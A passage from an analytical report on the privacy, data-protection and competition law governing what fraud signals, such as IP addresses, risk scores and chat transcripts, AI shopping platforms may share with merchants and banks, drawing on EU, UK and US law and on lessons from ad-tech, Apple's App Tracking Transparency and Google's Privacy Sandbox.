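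Member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the GDPR's existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) describes the same text as a "relative definition" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. The Court already reads the existing definition as relative, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Neither version would change the answer for a merchant that knows the buyer's name. The European Parliament has yet to take a position and should do so in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, so the current law will apply for some time.

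### A legal basis for the disclosure

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. OpenAI can send the delivery address because the shop can't carry out the contract without it. But the shop doesn't need an IP address to deliver a coffee machine, so sharing the IP address requires another basis. Consent works badly for fraud prevention because people must be free to refuse it, and thieves would refuse.

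That leaves legitimate interest, which has a three-part test.

1. The platform or a third party must have a legitimate interest. Recital 47 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory introduction, says that processing "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" is one. Because a third party's interest counts, the platform can rely on the merchant's wish to avoid chargebacks.
2. The disclosure must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work about as well. A merchant that only compares the buyer's location with the delivery address could manage with a city or region. One that wants to detect forty orders from the same connection needs the full IP address, or a code that stays the same for that connection.
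3. The user's interests must not outweigh the merchant's. Much depends on what the user would reasonably expect. Someone buying a coffee machine probably expects the shop to check for fraud, but may not expect fifty shops to receive their IP address because an assistant compared prices.

The Court applies the necessity requirement strictly. In a 2024 case about the Dutch tennis federation selling its members' details to sponsors, it accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate but noted that the federation could have asked its members first. A platform could argue that asking users first would defeat the purpose of a fraud check. That argument wouldn't apply if the merchant wanted the signals for marketing or personalized prices, and the legal basis for fraud checks wouldn't cover those uses.

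A May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), since replaced, listed factors for applying the test to further uses of data read from a device, including the person's expectations and whether the person is a child. It also ruled out processing based on monitoring large parts of someone's online activity. By that standard, a platform could more easily defend sharing the IP address from one order than a score built from a year of conversations.

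Users can object to sharing that rests on legitimate interest. The platform can continue sharing if it has compelling grounds, and preventing fraud would probably qualify.

UK law is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including the prevention of crime, for which a company doesn't have to weigh its interest against the user's. A UK platform that shares data to prevent fraud could therefore skip the third part of the test, but it would still have to show that the disclosure was necessary.

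These rules do not require a platform to share user signals. But a platform that refuses to share them with merchants on privacy grounds, while using them itself, may attract competition complaints like those Apple and Google have faced.

### Permission to read the device

Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, another EU law, a company generally needs consent to store information on someone's phone or computer, or to read information already there. It doesn't need consent if it does this to transmit a communication, or if doing so is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies even to information that isn't personal data, and where consent is required, a company can't rely on a legitimate interest under the GDPR instead.

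Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how the platform obtained the signal. Any server receives an IP address when a device connects to it, so a platform that only logs the address usually reads nothing from the device. Regulators still apply the rule to some IP addresses, and companies dispute which ones it covers. A script that requests the phone's time zone, or builds a fingerprint from its fonts and graphics, clearly reads data from the device.

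ChatGPT can read the size of the window without consent if it needs the size to display the page properly. Sending the size to a merchant for a fraud check serves a different purpose. A platform could argue that the user asked to buy something and that no shop sells online without checking for fraud, so the check is part of the requested service. However, EU regulators judge what is "strictly necessary" from the user's point of view. They said in 2012 that the exception covers cookies that protect a service the user requested, but not cookies that protect other services. In an agent purchase, the user has arguably requested both the assistant and the sale, so either side could cite that guidance.

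The UK mostly settled the point in its 2025 Act, which lists preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the requested service as an example of something strictly necessary.

The Digital Omnibus probably won't settle the question for the EU. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission wanted to move the device rule into the GDPR where personal data is involved. According to Rijo, member states removed that change and instead listed six purposes that need no consent. White says one of them is ensuring the security of the user's device. That wording protects the buyer's laptop, but a shop worried about chargebacks wants to protect its own revenue. The Council of the EU's May draft was narrower still, because it tied the security exemption to software updates that the user could turn off.

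Lobby groups disagree about when data processing should require consent. BSA, a software industry group, wants no consent requirement for low-risk processing, in which it includes fraud prevention and detection. EDRi (2026) wants a consent-free security exemption that excludes fingerprinting and persistent identifiers, keeps retention short, and bans reuse. Under EDRi's version, a merchant could probably still receive an IP address, but a device fingerprint would need the user's consent, even when it might be evidence against that user.

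### Who is responsible, and what users must be told

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor. Despite its name, a payment processor is often a controller, because it runs fraud models for its own purposes.

In an agent purchase, the platform and the merchant are most likely separate controllers, each responsible for its own copy of the data. Google's assurance that merchants "retain full ownership" of their customer relationships and data doesn't change this, because the GDPR doesn't assign the controller role by ownership. Google keeps its own record of each order until the user asks for it to be deleted, while the merchant follows its own retention policy. A buyer who wants both copies deleted therefore has to ask both companies, and the merchant may have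 to keep its copy for accounting reasons.

The platform and the merchant could be jointly responsible for the transfer. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German clothing retailer put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting that data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A merchant that uses the Universal Commerce Protocol to block a checkout until the platform supplies an IP address helps decide whether the data is sent, so a court might treat it as a joint controller of the transfer. The merchant would then need an agreement with each platform about who answers users' requests, which is awkward because the protocol requires no prior registration.

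The platform must tell users what it shares, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and with which recipients or kinds of recipient. A general notice may only need to say "merchants you buy from". But in *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court held that someone who asks is normally entitled to know the actual recipients. A platform that sent signals with every catalogue search would have to be able to list every shop its agent had queried.

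The merchant, too, must tell the buyer about data it got from other sources, within a month at most, and no later than its first message to the buyer if it uses the data to get in touch. For most shops, a link in the order confirmation would be enough. Neither company has to publish the rule it uses to flag suspicious orders.

### When a score brings more duties than raw data

A risk score reveals much less than the IP address, fingerprint and purchase history behind it, so sending only the score fits the GDPR's principle that companies should use no more data than they need. But doing so can leave the platform with more legal duties than sending the raw signals would.

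Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a bank refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described in general terms how it worked, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

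OpenAI's delegated payment has a similar structure. If the processor's or merchant's software declines an order because of OpenAI's score, OpenAI could legally be the decision-maker. The "action" field strengthens that argument, since "blocked" is closer to a decision than a score is. If OpenAI sent the IP address instead, the merchant's software would have to evaluate it, and any duties under Article 22 would fall on the merchant.

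Two things could keep a platform's score outside the rule. The recipient might not draw strongly on it, for example if it is one of fifty inputs or if a person reviews flagged orders. The effect on the buyer may also be too small. Refusing a loan is significant, but someone turned down for a coffee machine can usually buy one elsewhere. It isn't obvious how small the effect must be, though. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check, and nobody in the Court of Justice proceedings seems to have thought the sum too small. A declined order would also matter more if thousands of shops relied on the same platform's score, because they could all refuse the buyer.

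If Article 22 does apply, the platform may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the user explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also offer human review and a chance to contest the result. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it would have to explain in plain terms how it used the person's data to reach the score, so giving only a score of 10 on an undefined scale would not be enough. It would also have to show any trade secrets to a regulator or court.

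A merchant could greatly reduce the problem by responding to a bad score only with an identity check. An honest buyer would then lose a minute but still get the coffee machine.

EU rules on automated decisions may loosen. Under the Council of the EU's May draft, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, but should choose the least intrusive of equally effective systems. The UK's 2025 Act already allows most automated decisions if the company tells the person and offers human review. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it.

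### Messages, sales and credit reports in US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communication and storage services may disclose. It distinguishes the contents of a communication (its substance or meaning) from other records about the customer. A service covered by the Act generally may not disclose contents unless consent or another exception applies. It may disclose other records, such as an IP address, to any private party, but separate rules govern disclosure to the government.

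Records can be hard to distinguish from the contents of a communication. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Facebook ID and the address of the page being viewed were records, but suggested that a web address containing search terms could reveal contents. By that reasoning, an AI platform could tell a shop where a user connected from, but would need to be more careful about sharing a query such as "quiet espresso machine for someone with arthritis".

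It's unclear whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store files for customers. A user's message to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI itself, and the Act lets the recipient of a message disclose it or consent to its disclosure. The Act also protects stored files only if the provider can't use them for anything beyond storage and processing, and many AI companies use conversations to improve their models. In 2024, a California appeals court relied on similar reasoning to hold that Snap and Meta could not use the Act to resist a subpoena for a user's messages. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the case.

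California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents opt out when a business sells their personal information or shares it for targeted advertising. A sale includes any disclosure for money "or other valuable consideration". In a case that the cosmetics chain Sephora settled for $1.2 million in 2022, the state's attorney general alleged that Sephora had sold personal information by letting other companies track its customers in return for analytics and advertising services. A platform that earns a commission on each order might face the same claim if it sends merchants device data.

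The platform has two main defences against a claim that it sells user data. First, a disclosure isn't a sale if the consumer directs the business to make it, which clearly covers the delivery address and less clearly covers the time zone. Second, sending data to a service provider that works for the platform under a suitable contract isn't a sale, and the provider may also use the data to detect fraud. A fraud vendor hired by the platform counts as a service provider, but a merchant that uses the data for its own decisions does not.

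California's security exceptions let a business keep data it needs for security after a customer asks for deletion, and use sensitive data to resist fraud, but some disclosures about fraud may still count as sales. Virginia's privacy law gives companies more freedom because it doesn't restrict their ability to prevent or detect fraud, and many other states have copied its approach.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a financial privacy law, usually requires banks and other financial institutions to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before sharing their information with unrelated companies. The Act makes an exception for preventing fraud and unauthorised transactions, so an issuer could tell an AI platform that a payment was fraudulent. The platform could then use that information only for that purpose. An AI platform that offers a wallet may itself count as a financial institution,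 depending on how much of the payment it handles.

A platform that sells scores also has to consider the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the Act, a consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee or as part of a cooperative, in order to supply consumer reports. These cover matters such as a person's credit, character or personal characteristics, and help others decide on credit, insurance, employment or certain other transactions. An agency must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and investigate disputes. Anyone who refuses a consumer because of an agency's report must tell the consumer so.

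The Federal Trade Commission treated Certegy and TeleCheck, which advised shops whether to accept customers' cheques, as consumer reporting agencies. Certegy paid $3.5 million to settle charges in 2013, and TeleCheck paid the same amount in 2014. A platform that advises merchants whether to accept a card payment would be doing something similar.

The platform also has good arguments. A report based solely on a company's own dealings with the consumer isn't a consumer report, so OpenAI could probably describe how an account has behaved on ChatGPT. Adding chargeback data from thousands of merchants would make its score more accurate, but OpenAI would lose that protection. A platform could also argue that its score shows whether the buyer is the real cardholder, not whether the cardholder deserves credit. A federal appeals court held in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019) that a company is a consumer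 reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, so contracts that forbid merchants to use scores for credit or hiring would help the platform's case.

### An IP address, a score and a transcript

The table sorts the results for three disclosures by how firm they are.

| Disclosure | Largely settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| IP address to a merchant | EU and UK: it is personal data once the merchant has the buyer's name, and users must be told. US: the Stored Communications Act doesn't prevent it. | EU: whether the platform may send it before a purchase. California: whether it is a sale. |
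| Risk score to a bank | EU: a score can be an automated decision. US: financial privacy law lets the bank report fraud back. | EU: whether a declined payment is significant enough. US: whether the platform is a consumer reporting agency. |
| Part of a chat to a merchant | EU and UK: the platform may send no more than the dispute requires. US: the chat counts as contents if the Act applies. | EU: whether a card dispute justifies sending health data. US: whether the Act applies to chatbots. |

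In Europe, sending the IP address with the final order, as Google does, is the easiest case to justify, because the merchant has a sale to protect and the buyer would have revealed an IP address on the shop's own site. Sending it with every search is harder. A shop overwhelmed by automated searches has a legitimate interest in limiting them, but it could do that with a temporary code for each user. In California, the platform's best defence is that the buyer directed the disclosure, so the result may depend on how clearly the checkout screen shows what the merchant will receive.

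Neither of the main agent checkout standards sends a risk score directly from the platform to the issuing bank, so this case is partly hypothetical. If a platform began sending one, the bank would be in a stronger legal position than the platform. EU payments law expressly allows payment firms to process personal data to prevent fraud, but an AI company that isn't a payment firm can't use that permission. A bank also has years of spending history to compare with the score, so it is less likely than a small shop to draw strongly on the score. The platform would face the most legal risk if it charged banks for scores built from many companies' data, which is also the arrangement banks would find most useful.

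The chat transcript is the hardest case. If the customer falsely denies ordering the coffee machine, the chat would probably win the dispute for the merchant, because it shows the customer choosing the machine and approving the price. But it also shows that the customer has arthritis and needs a machine with a large handle.

In the EU and the UK, health data needs a justification beyond the ordinary legal basis. One accepted justification is that the data is necessary for a legal claim, and the GDPR's recitals extend this to out-of-court procedures. A chargeback might count as such a procedure, although it runs under a card network's contract. Even then, the merchant doesn't need to know about the arthritis, so the platform could send the item, the price and the time of approval and leave out the conversation.

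US law may prevent a platform from sharing the whole transcript with a merchant. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the platform may disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, but this exception doesn't mention the merchant's. A customer who is lying won't consent, so the platform would need to get consent at the time of purchase, and a sentence deep in its terms of service might not be enough. Suing wouldn't get the merchant the chat from the platform either, because courts have generally held that a civil subpoena can't override the ban on disclosing contents. The merchant would have to demand the chat from the customer.

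A signed mandate avoids most of these difficulties if the user addresses it to the merchant when placing the order. The Act lets a service deliver a message to its intended recipient, so it wouldn't matter whether a chatbot counts as a communication service. The merchant would already have the record when the dispute began.

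## What advertising technology shows about sharing and withholding

Privacy law lets an AI platform send merchants some user data but rarely obliges it to, so the platform mostly decides for itself. Online advertising companies have faced the same decision and have made mistakes both in sharing data and in withholding it. Advertising exchanges sent details of people's browsing to thousands of companies and couldn't control how those companies used them. Apple later restricted what other companies could learn about iPhone users, and Google planned something similar for its Chrome browser. Competition authorities suspected both of protecting their own advertising businesses as well as their users.

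### One page view, thousands of recipients

When someone opens a web page with advertising, companies usually bid for the ad space before the page finishes loading. EFF, a US digital rights group, and EPIC, a US privacy group, explain how this real-time bidding works.

1. The website or app sends information about the visitor and the page to a supply-side platform, which sells advertising space for publishers.
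2. The supply-side platform forwards the information to an advertising exchange, which runs the auction.
3. The exchange puts everything it has into a "bid request" and sends it to many potential buyers at once.
4. Demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers, decide what this visitor is worth to them and bid.
5. The winner's advertisement appears on the page. The losing bidders have received the same information as the winner, and nothing technical stops them from keeping it.

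Some bid requests contain little more than the type of device and a rough location. Others include the websites a person has visited, their presumed interests and even a health condition they have searched for, according to the ICO (2019), the UK's data protection regulator. *RTB online ad auctions*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), adds that bid requests sometimes contain GPS coordinates, and that they carry codes that let companies link one person's requests over time. A basic bid request isn't very different from the data Google sends a merchant with an order, but Google's data goes to one shop that has just made a sale.

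The best-known measurement of how often the advertising industry shares user data is ICCL (2022), which estimated that it shared data about people in the US and Europe 178 trillion times a year. The average American's data was shared 747 times a day, or about once every two minutes, and the average European's 376 times. Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the US. According to Silicon UK's *UK Web Users’ Data ‘Shared 987 Times Per Day’*, ICCL worked from a 30-day feed that Google provides to the industry. The total is probably too low because it leaves out Meta and Amazon. ICCL was in a legal fight with the industry at the time, and its figures don't measure how often the data was misused.

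Some recipients misused the bidding data. ICCL's *Note on scale of Real-Time Bidding data broadcasts* (2022) lists cases in which data brokers profiled Black Lives Matter protesters, US agencies tracked phones without a warrant, and a gay Catholic priest was outed through his use of the dating app Grindr. None of those responsible were the advertisers for whom the auctions existed.

The online advertising industry's main safeguard is the Transparency and Consent Framework, run by the trade body IAB Europe. Many European websites use it for their cookie pop-ups. The pop-up records the visitor's choices in a short code, the TC String, which each company in the chain can read to see what the visitor has agreed to. The safeguard works only if those companies respect the visitor's choices.

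In February 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and held it jointly responsible for the system. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024. The Court held that the TC String is personal data even if IAB Europe can't identify anyone from it directly, because it can ask its members for linked data, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains. It also held that IAB Europe is a joint controller for creating and distributing the strings, since it sets the binding technical rules. IAB Europe is responsible for what publishers and advertising companies do with the data afterwards only if it influenced the purposes and means, according to SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF*.

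The Belgian court applied this ruling on 14 May 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but endorsed the authority's reasoning and confirmed the fine. The court refused to hold IAB Europe responsible for what happens entirely within OpenRTB, the protocol that carries the bid requests.

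IAB Europe is therefore responsible for the record of a person's choice, and each bidder is responsible for its own use of the person's data. That is fair to IAB Europe, but a regulator would have to pursue thousands of bidders one at a time. The agent checkout standards have a similar weakness. The Universal Commerce Protocol only recommends a limit on keeping signals, which a merchant can ignore as easily as a bidder can ignore a TC String. The ruling may also make the maintainer of such a standard jointly responsible for the transmission of user data if the standard sets binding rules for it.

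### What Apple withheld and what it kept

Before April 2021, an iPhone app could usually read the phone's Identifier for Advertisers, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. A game could pass the code to an advertising network, which could then work out that the phone's owner had bought shoes in a shop's app. Under App Tracking Transparency, Apple began to give apps the code only if the user agreed in a prompt that Apple largely wrote.

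Apple kept a way to personalise its own advertising, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication reporting the findings of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. Apple's advertising draws on data from its own services that smaller app publishers can't match. Because it doesn't use the identifier or combine data across companies, Apple never had to show users its own tracking prompt. Where Apple asked for consent, it used a gentler prompt that referred to "personalised advertising", while other companies' apps had to show a warning hand and the word "tracking".

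After the launch, 11% to 15% of users agreed to tracking. By early 2026 the industry average had reached 38%, according to the measurement company Adjust, though the two figures may not cover the same apps. The financial effect is harder to establish. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would reduce its sales by about $10 billion that year, but this was a forecast from a company that had campaigned against the change. In a four-year study, Reinhold Kesler compared Apple's App Store with Google Play and found that the framework increased the share of apps charging an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in 10,000. Developers evidently did not replace advertising with paid downloads, but this result doesn't show how much advertising income they lost.

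### Competition cases against Apple

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its App Tracking Transparency framework. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the framework's aim but judged Apple's implementation "neither necessary for nor proportionate" to that aim. App publishers often need a user's consent under data protection law anyway, so their users had to answer two overlapping requests. The authority concluded that this was needlessly complicated and disadvantaged smaller publishers. In January 2026, a Paris judge declined to suspend the framework in France, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*.

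The Italian Competition Authority (2025) added a fine of €98.6 million in December 2025. It concluded that the lower consent rates had reduced developers' advertising revenue and benefited Apple's advertising division, according to JURIST's *Italy fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025). The Italian data protection authority had advised that Apple could have protected privacy about as well with less restrictive measures. MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025) reports that Apple said it would appeal. Apple had earlier warned that regulatory pressure might force it to withdraw the feature from the EU.

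In Germany, the Bundeskartellamt said in February 2025 that Apple's conduct might amount to self-preferencing, or favouring its own services over competitors'. The case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments. Apple will drop the hand symbol and the word "tracking", align the wording of the two prompts, and let publishers combine its prompt with their own consent request. Publishers will also get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of one or two sentences. An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years. Apple offered the commitments but rejected the authority's assessment.

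The complainants and Apple can both claim something from this outcome. In *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), ZAW, the German advertising association, describes a clear finding that Apple broke competition law and complains that the commitments don't go far enough. PPC Land reports that the case closed without a fine or a formal finding of infringement, which would have helped firms seeking damages from Apple in court. The commitments cover only users in Germany. But according to a developer's summary of Apple's documentation in Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* forum, the new prompt is also the only one available in France, Italy, Poland and Romania from version 27.2 of Apple's phone software.

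Apple faces a £2 billion lawsuit in London on behalf of app developers over its App Tracking Transparency rule. It has replied that it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). This is true in a narrow sense, because the rule restricts combining data across companies and Apple doesn't do that. But Apple has less need to, since it has its own app store, payment service and news service. The same rule therefore burdens Apple very little and a small game studio a great deal.

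Privacy groups have defended Apple's App Tracking Transparency framework. EPIC argues in its response to the competition cases that people had no way to see or stop tracking across apps before 2021, and that the law had not kept up. Germany's data protection authorities also viewed the framework favourably, though they didn't consider it legally necessary. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, agreed that Apple may protect its users beyond the legal minimum, as long as the extra rules don't favour its own services.

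The exception for attribution, which means measuring which advertisement led to a download, shows how hard that condition is to apply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, notes that the German authority also asked the industry about Apple's practice of attribution without explicit consent. Apple could reword its prompts entirely and still have better information about whether its own advertisements worked.

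### Google's unfinished replacement for cookies

Google tried to solve the problem technically. A third-party cookie is a small file that an outside company stores in a person's browser through the websites they visit, to recognise that browser on each site. Google planned to remove these cookies from Chrome and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Chrome would work out a few of a person's interests, share only those with advertisers, and run part of the advertising auction on the person's device.

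Google also sells advertising, and it would have kept its own data from services such as Search and YouTube after its rivals lost the use of cookies. In February 2022, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) therefore accepted legally binding commitments from Google. According to IAPP's *UK competition regulator, Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2022), Google agreed to limit data sharing among its own services, to accept oversight by the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator, and to restrict cookies only once the CMA approved. In return, the CMA closed its case without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

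The switch never happened. In July 2024, Google proposed asking Chrome users to choose, and in April 2025 it dropped that prompt too. Google (2025) told the CMA that circumstances had changed considerably. The timeline in the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* shows that the authority published outside companies' tests of the tools in June 2025. The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, as Google was retiring several of the tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority issued decision releasing commitments*.

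The CMA (2025) credits the commitments with keeping Google from favouring its own advertising services, and it may well be right. But after years of work by Google and two regulators, Chrome still allows third-party cookies. The commitments controlled how Google could withhold data but did not make it finish the replacement tools.

### When the law requires a platform to share

The EU's Digital Markets Act takes a different approach, setting extra rules for a few very large platforms it calls gatekeepers, including Apple and Google. Some of these rules require gatekeepers to give data to competitors, which can conflict with the GDPR. In October 2025, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on applying the two laws together. Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, lists topics including consent, app distribution, requests for access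 to data, and messaging between rival services. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) counts more than 100 responses to the draft. The Commission expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

A letter from the Board's chair, Talus (2026), shows how the combination works in practice. The Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data about what people search for and click on. Talus points out that this anonymisation covers only the person who typed the search. If someone searches for a named neighbour's criminal record, removing the searcher's identity does not anonymise the neighbour, whose data the GDPR still protects. Google and the rival search engine are separate controllers, so each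 must comply with the GDPR separately. The Board also warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

An AI platform's records would have the same gap. The platform could remove the account holder's name from a conversation before passing it to a bank, but the conversation might still mention the account holder's mother, her illness and her address.

### Three tests for an AI platform

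Apple's cases suggest checking whether a platform follows the rules it sets for others. OpenAI can reasonably use connection and device data for fraud checks without giving that data to everyone else, because users have already trusted OpenAI with it and have not yet trusted a shop with it. The fair comparison is therefore between the platform's own services and rival services that do the same job. OpenAI would repeat Apple's mistake if it used a buyer's device history to vouch for orders paid with ChatGPT Wallet, but told merchants that privacy prevented it from doing the same when that buyer used another company's wallet. It could avoid this by vouching in both cases or in neither.

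Real-time bidding raises a second test, whether the platform can limit what recipients do with the data. This depends on how many recipients there are, whether they have signed anything, and whether the platform would notice a breach. When someone buys a coffee machine, the data may go to only one merchant, but the other two conditions depend on the checkout route. Merchants that build OpenAI's checkout interface deal with OpenAI directly, so OpenAI can cut off a merchant that misuses data. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a platform and a merchant can trade without registering with each other, so there may be no contract to enforce. Misuse is also easier to detect for some data than for others. A platform could give each shop a different forwarding email address for the same buyer, and marketing from a stranger would then show which shop had passed the address on, but an IP address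 can't be marked in this way.

The last test is whether outsiders can check the platform's figures. Advertisers have struggled to do this for years. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that transparency has improved only piecemeal since the Digital Markets Act. Advertisers and publishers still can't make informed decisions about where to spend resources, even when they are trying to avoid fraud. The CMA's arrangement with Google was better because outside companies could test the tools and the regulator published the results.

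A merchant can check a platform's claims more easily than an advertiser can, since chargebacks eventually show which orders were fraudulent. But a small shop receives too few chargebacks to do this. Suppose a platform says that 1% of the orders it rates as safe are fraudulent, and the true rate is 2%. A shop with 100 such orders would expect one fraud if the platform were right and two if it were wrong. Even if the platform were right, the shop would see two or more about a quarter of the time, so it couldn't tell which rate was true. A shop with 10,000 orders would expect 100 frauds or 200, and could easily tell. Payment processors, card networks and the largest retailers can therefore check a platform's scores, and small shops have to rely on them to do so and publish the results.

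### Lost revenue and stolen goods

When Apple restricted its advertising identifier, publishers earned less because they could no longer target advertisements as well. A merchant without fraud signals may lose the goods themselves to a thief, so it has a stronger reason than a publisher for wanting data. It also usually needs much less, because it is judging one order. An advertising network tries to predict what a person will buy next, so data from every extra website helps.

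The difference also changes which remedies work. Germany's competition authority wanted Apple's prompts to let users choose freely, and it expects app publishers to accept whatever consent rate results. Fraud checks can't depend on users' consent in the same way, because thieves would refuse to share their data.

Competition law may help merchants less than it helped app publishers, because Apple's advertising business competes with the publishers', while a coffee machine shop doesn't compete with ChatGPT. A rival wallet or fraud vendor would have a complaint closer to the publishers'. The Italian decision might still help merchants, because it treated Apple's terms as an "exploitative abuse", which covers unfair terms imposed on business customers as well as harm to rivals. However, this category applies only to dominant companies, so a regulator would first have to establish that an AI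 platform was dominant in some market.

Checking the figures could also help fraudsters, who would study a published scoring method closely to defeat it. Advertising has less of this problem because people who see advertisements rarely try to defeat the targeting. Outside testers would have to report how accurate a platform's scores are without revealing which signals produce them.

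## Why a platform may share too little or too much

An AI platform has mixed motives when it decides what to tell merchants, as Apple did when its privacy rules also suited its advertising business. Sharing user data can reduce trust in the platform, lower its commission and expose it to legal risk, while withholding data can lose it orders. Some of the companies asking for the data want it for reasons unrelated to fraud.

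### What a platform gains by keeping quiet

People tell assistants about their health, debts and families, so a platform depends on their trust. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. A user who learned that a shop had received their IP address might not care that the address was shared for a fraud check.

Signals can also help a shop draw customers away from the platform. A shop that recognises a returning buyer can offer a discount for ordering directly next time, and the platform earns no commission on direct orders.

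Commission can discourage a platform from sharing signals even when sharing drives no customers away. The coffee machine shop earns $80 on an honest sale and loses $340 on a fraudulent one. Suppose these figures already include a $12 commission on each order, which the platform keeps even if the order is fraudulent. If 10% of 1,000 orders are fraudulent and the shop has no signal, it should accept them all, and the platform earns $12,000. If the platform shares a signal that flags 80% of fraudulent orders and 5% of honest ones, the shop declines the 125 flagged orders. The shop gains $23,600, but the platform loses $1,500 in commission.

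At a 25% fraud rate, the platform instead earns more by sharing the signal, because the shop would otherwise refuse every order. Sharing raises the platform's earnings from nothing to about $9,150, on about 760 accepted orders. A platform that cared only about commission would therefore start sharing when merchants were about to stop accepting its orders, after they had already lost a lot of money. In the 10% case, the shop could pay the platform $5,000 for the signal and both would be better off, but the shop would need to know that the signal was good before paying.

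Lawyers may advise a platform not to share signals about its users, or even not to look for them. If a platform gives an order a high risk score and forwards it anyway, the score becomes evidence that the platform knew of the danger. Moderating users' posts once created a similar legal risk in the US. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Congress removed that risk the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, but Section 230 probably would not protect a company whose own agent places an order.

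### What pushes a platform to share

Merchants can refuse orders they know too little about, and a platform whose purchases often fail will lose users. Rivals that share more add to the pressure. Google sends merchants the buyer's IP address and time zone, so a merchant may approve an order from Google that it would decline from a platform that sent neither. A platform also loses money directly to fraud if it runs a wallet or acts as the merchant of record.

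The same pressures can lead a platform to share too much. Sending ten more fields costs the platform almost nothing, while the user loses privacy without noticing. If platforms compete to have their orders approved, each has a reason to send a little more than the others, whether or not the extra fields help catch thieves.

### Why good platforms may not prove it

One economic argument is that no law should be needed here. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers with good news will disclose it voluntarily, and buyers will then assume the worst of those who stay silent.

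Suppose four platforms send the shop equal numbers of orders, with fraud rates of 2%, 6%, 10% and 14%. If none discloses its rate, the shop assumes the 8% average and expects to earn $46.40 per order. The platform with 2% fraud can show that its orders earn the shop $71.60 each and ask for a higher commission. The one with 6% is also below the average, so it discloses too. The shop now expects 12% fraud from the two remaining platforms, which gives the one with 10% a reason to disclose. Only the platform with 14% fraud stays silent, and the shop can infer its rate.

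This fails if the shop can't check the figures, and small shops usually can't. All four platforms would then claim 2%, so the shop would ignore the claims and go back to assuming 8%. The honest platform would gain nothing from its work against fraud.

The shop must also know that the platform has the information, and must be suspicious when the platform doesn't share it. People often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory games in which one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who tried to guess it. Players often hid low numbers, and the guessers guessed too high when a number was hidden.

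If a shop doesn't believe a platform's claim that its fraud rate is low, the platform could offer a guarantee instead. Promising to pay the shop $340 for every fraudulent order would cost the platform an average of $6.80 per order at a 2% fraud rate and $47.60 at 14%. Only a platform with little fraud could offer this guarantee cheaply, so the shop could trust the offer without seeing any user data.

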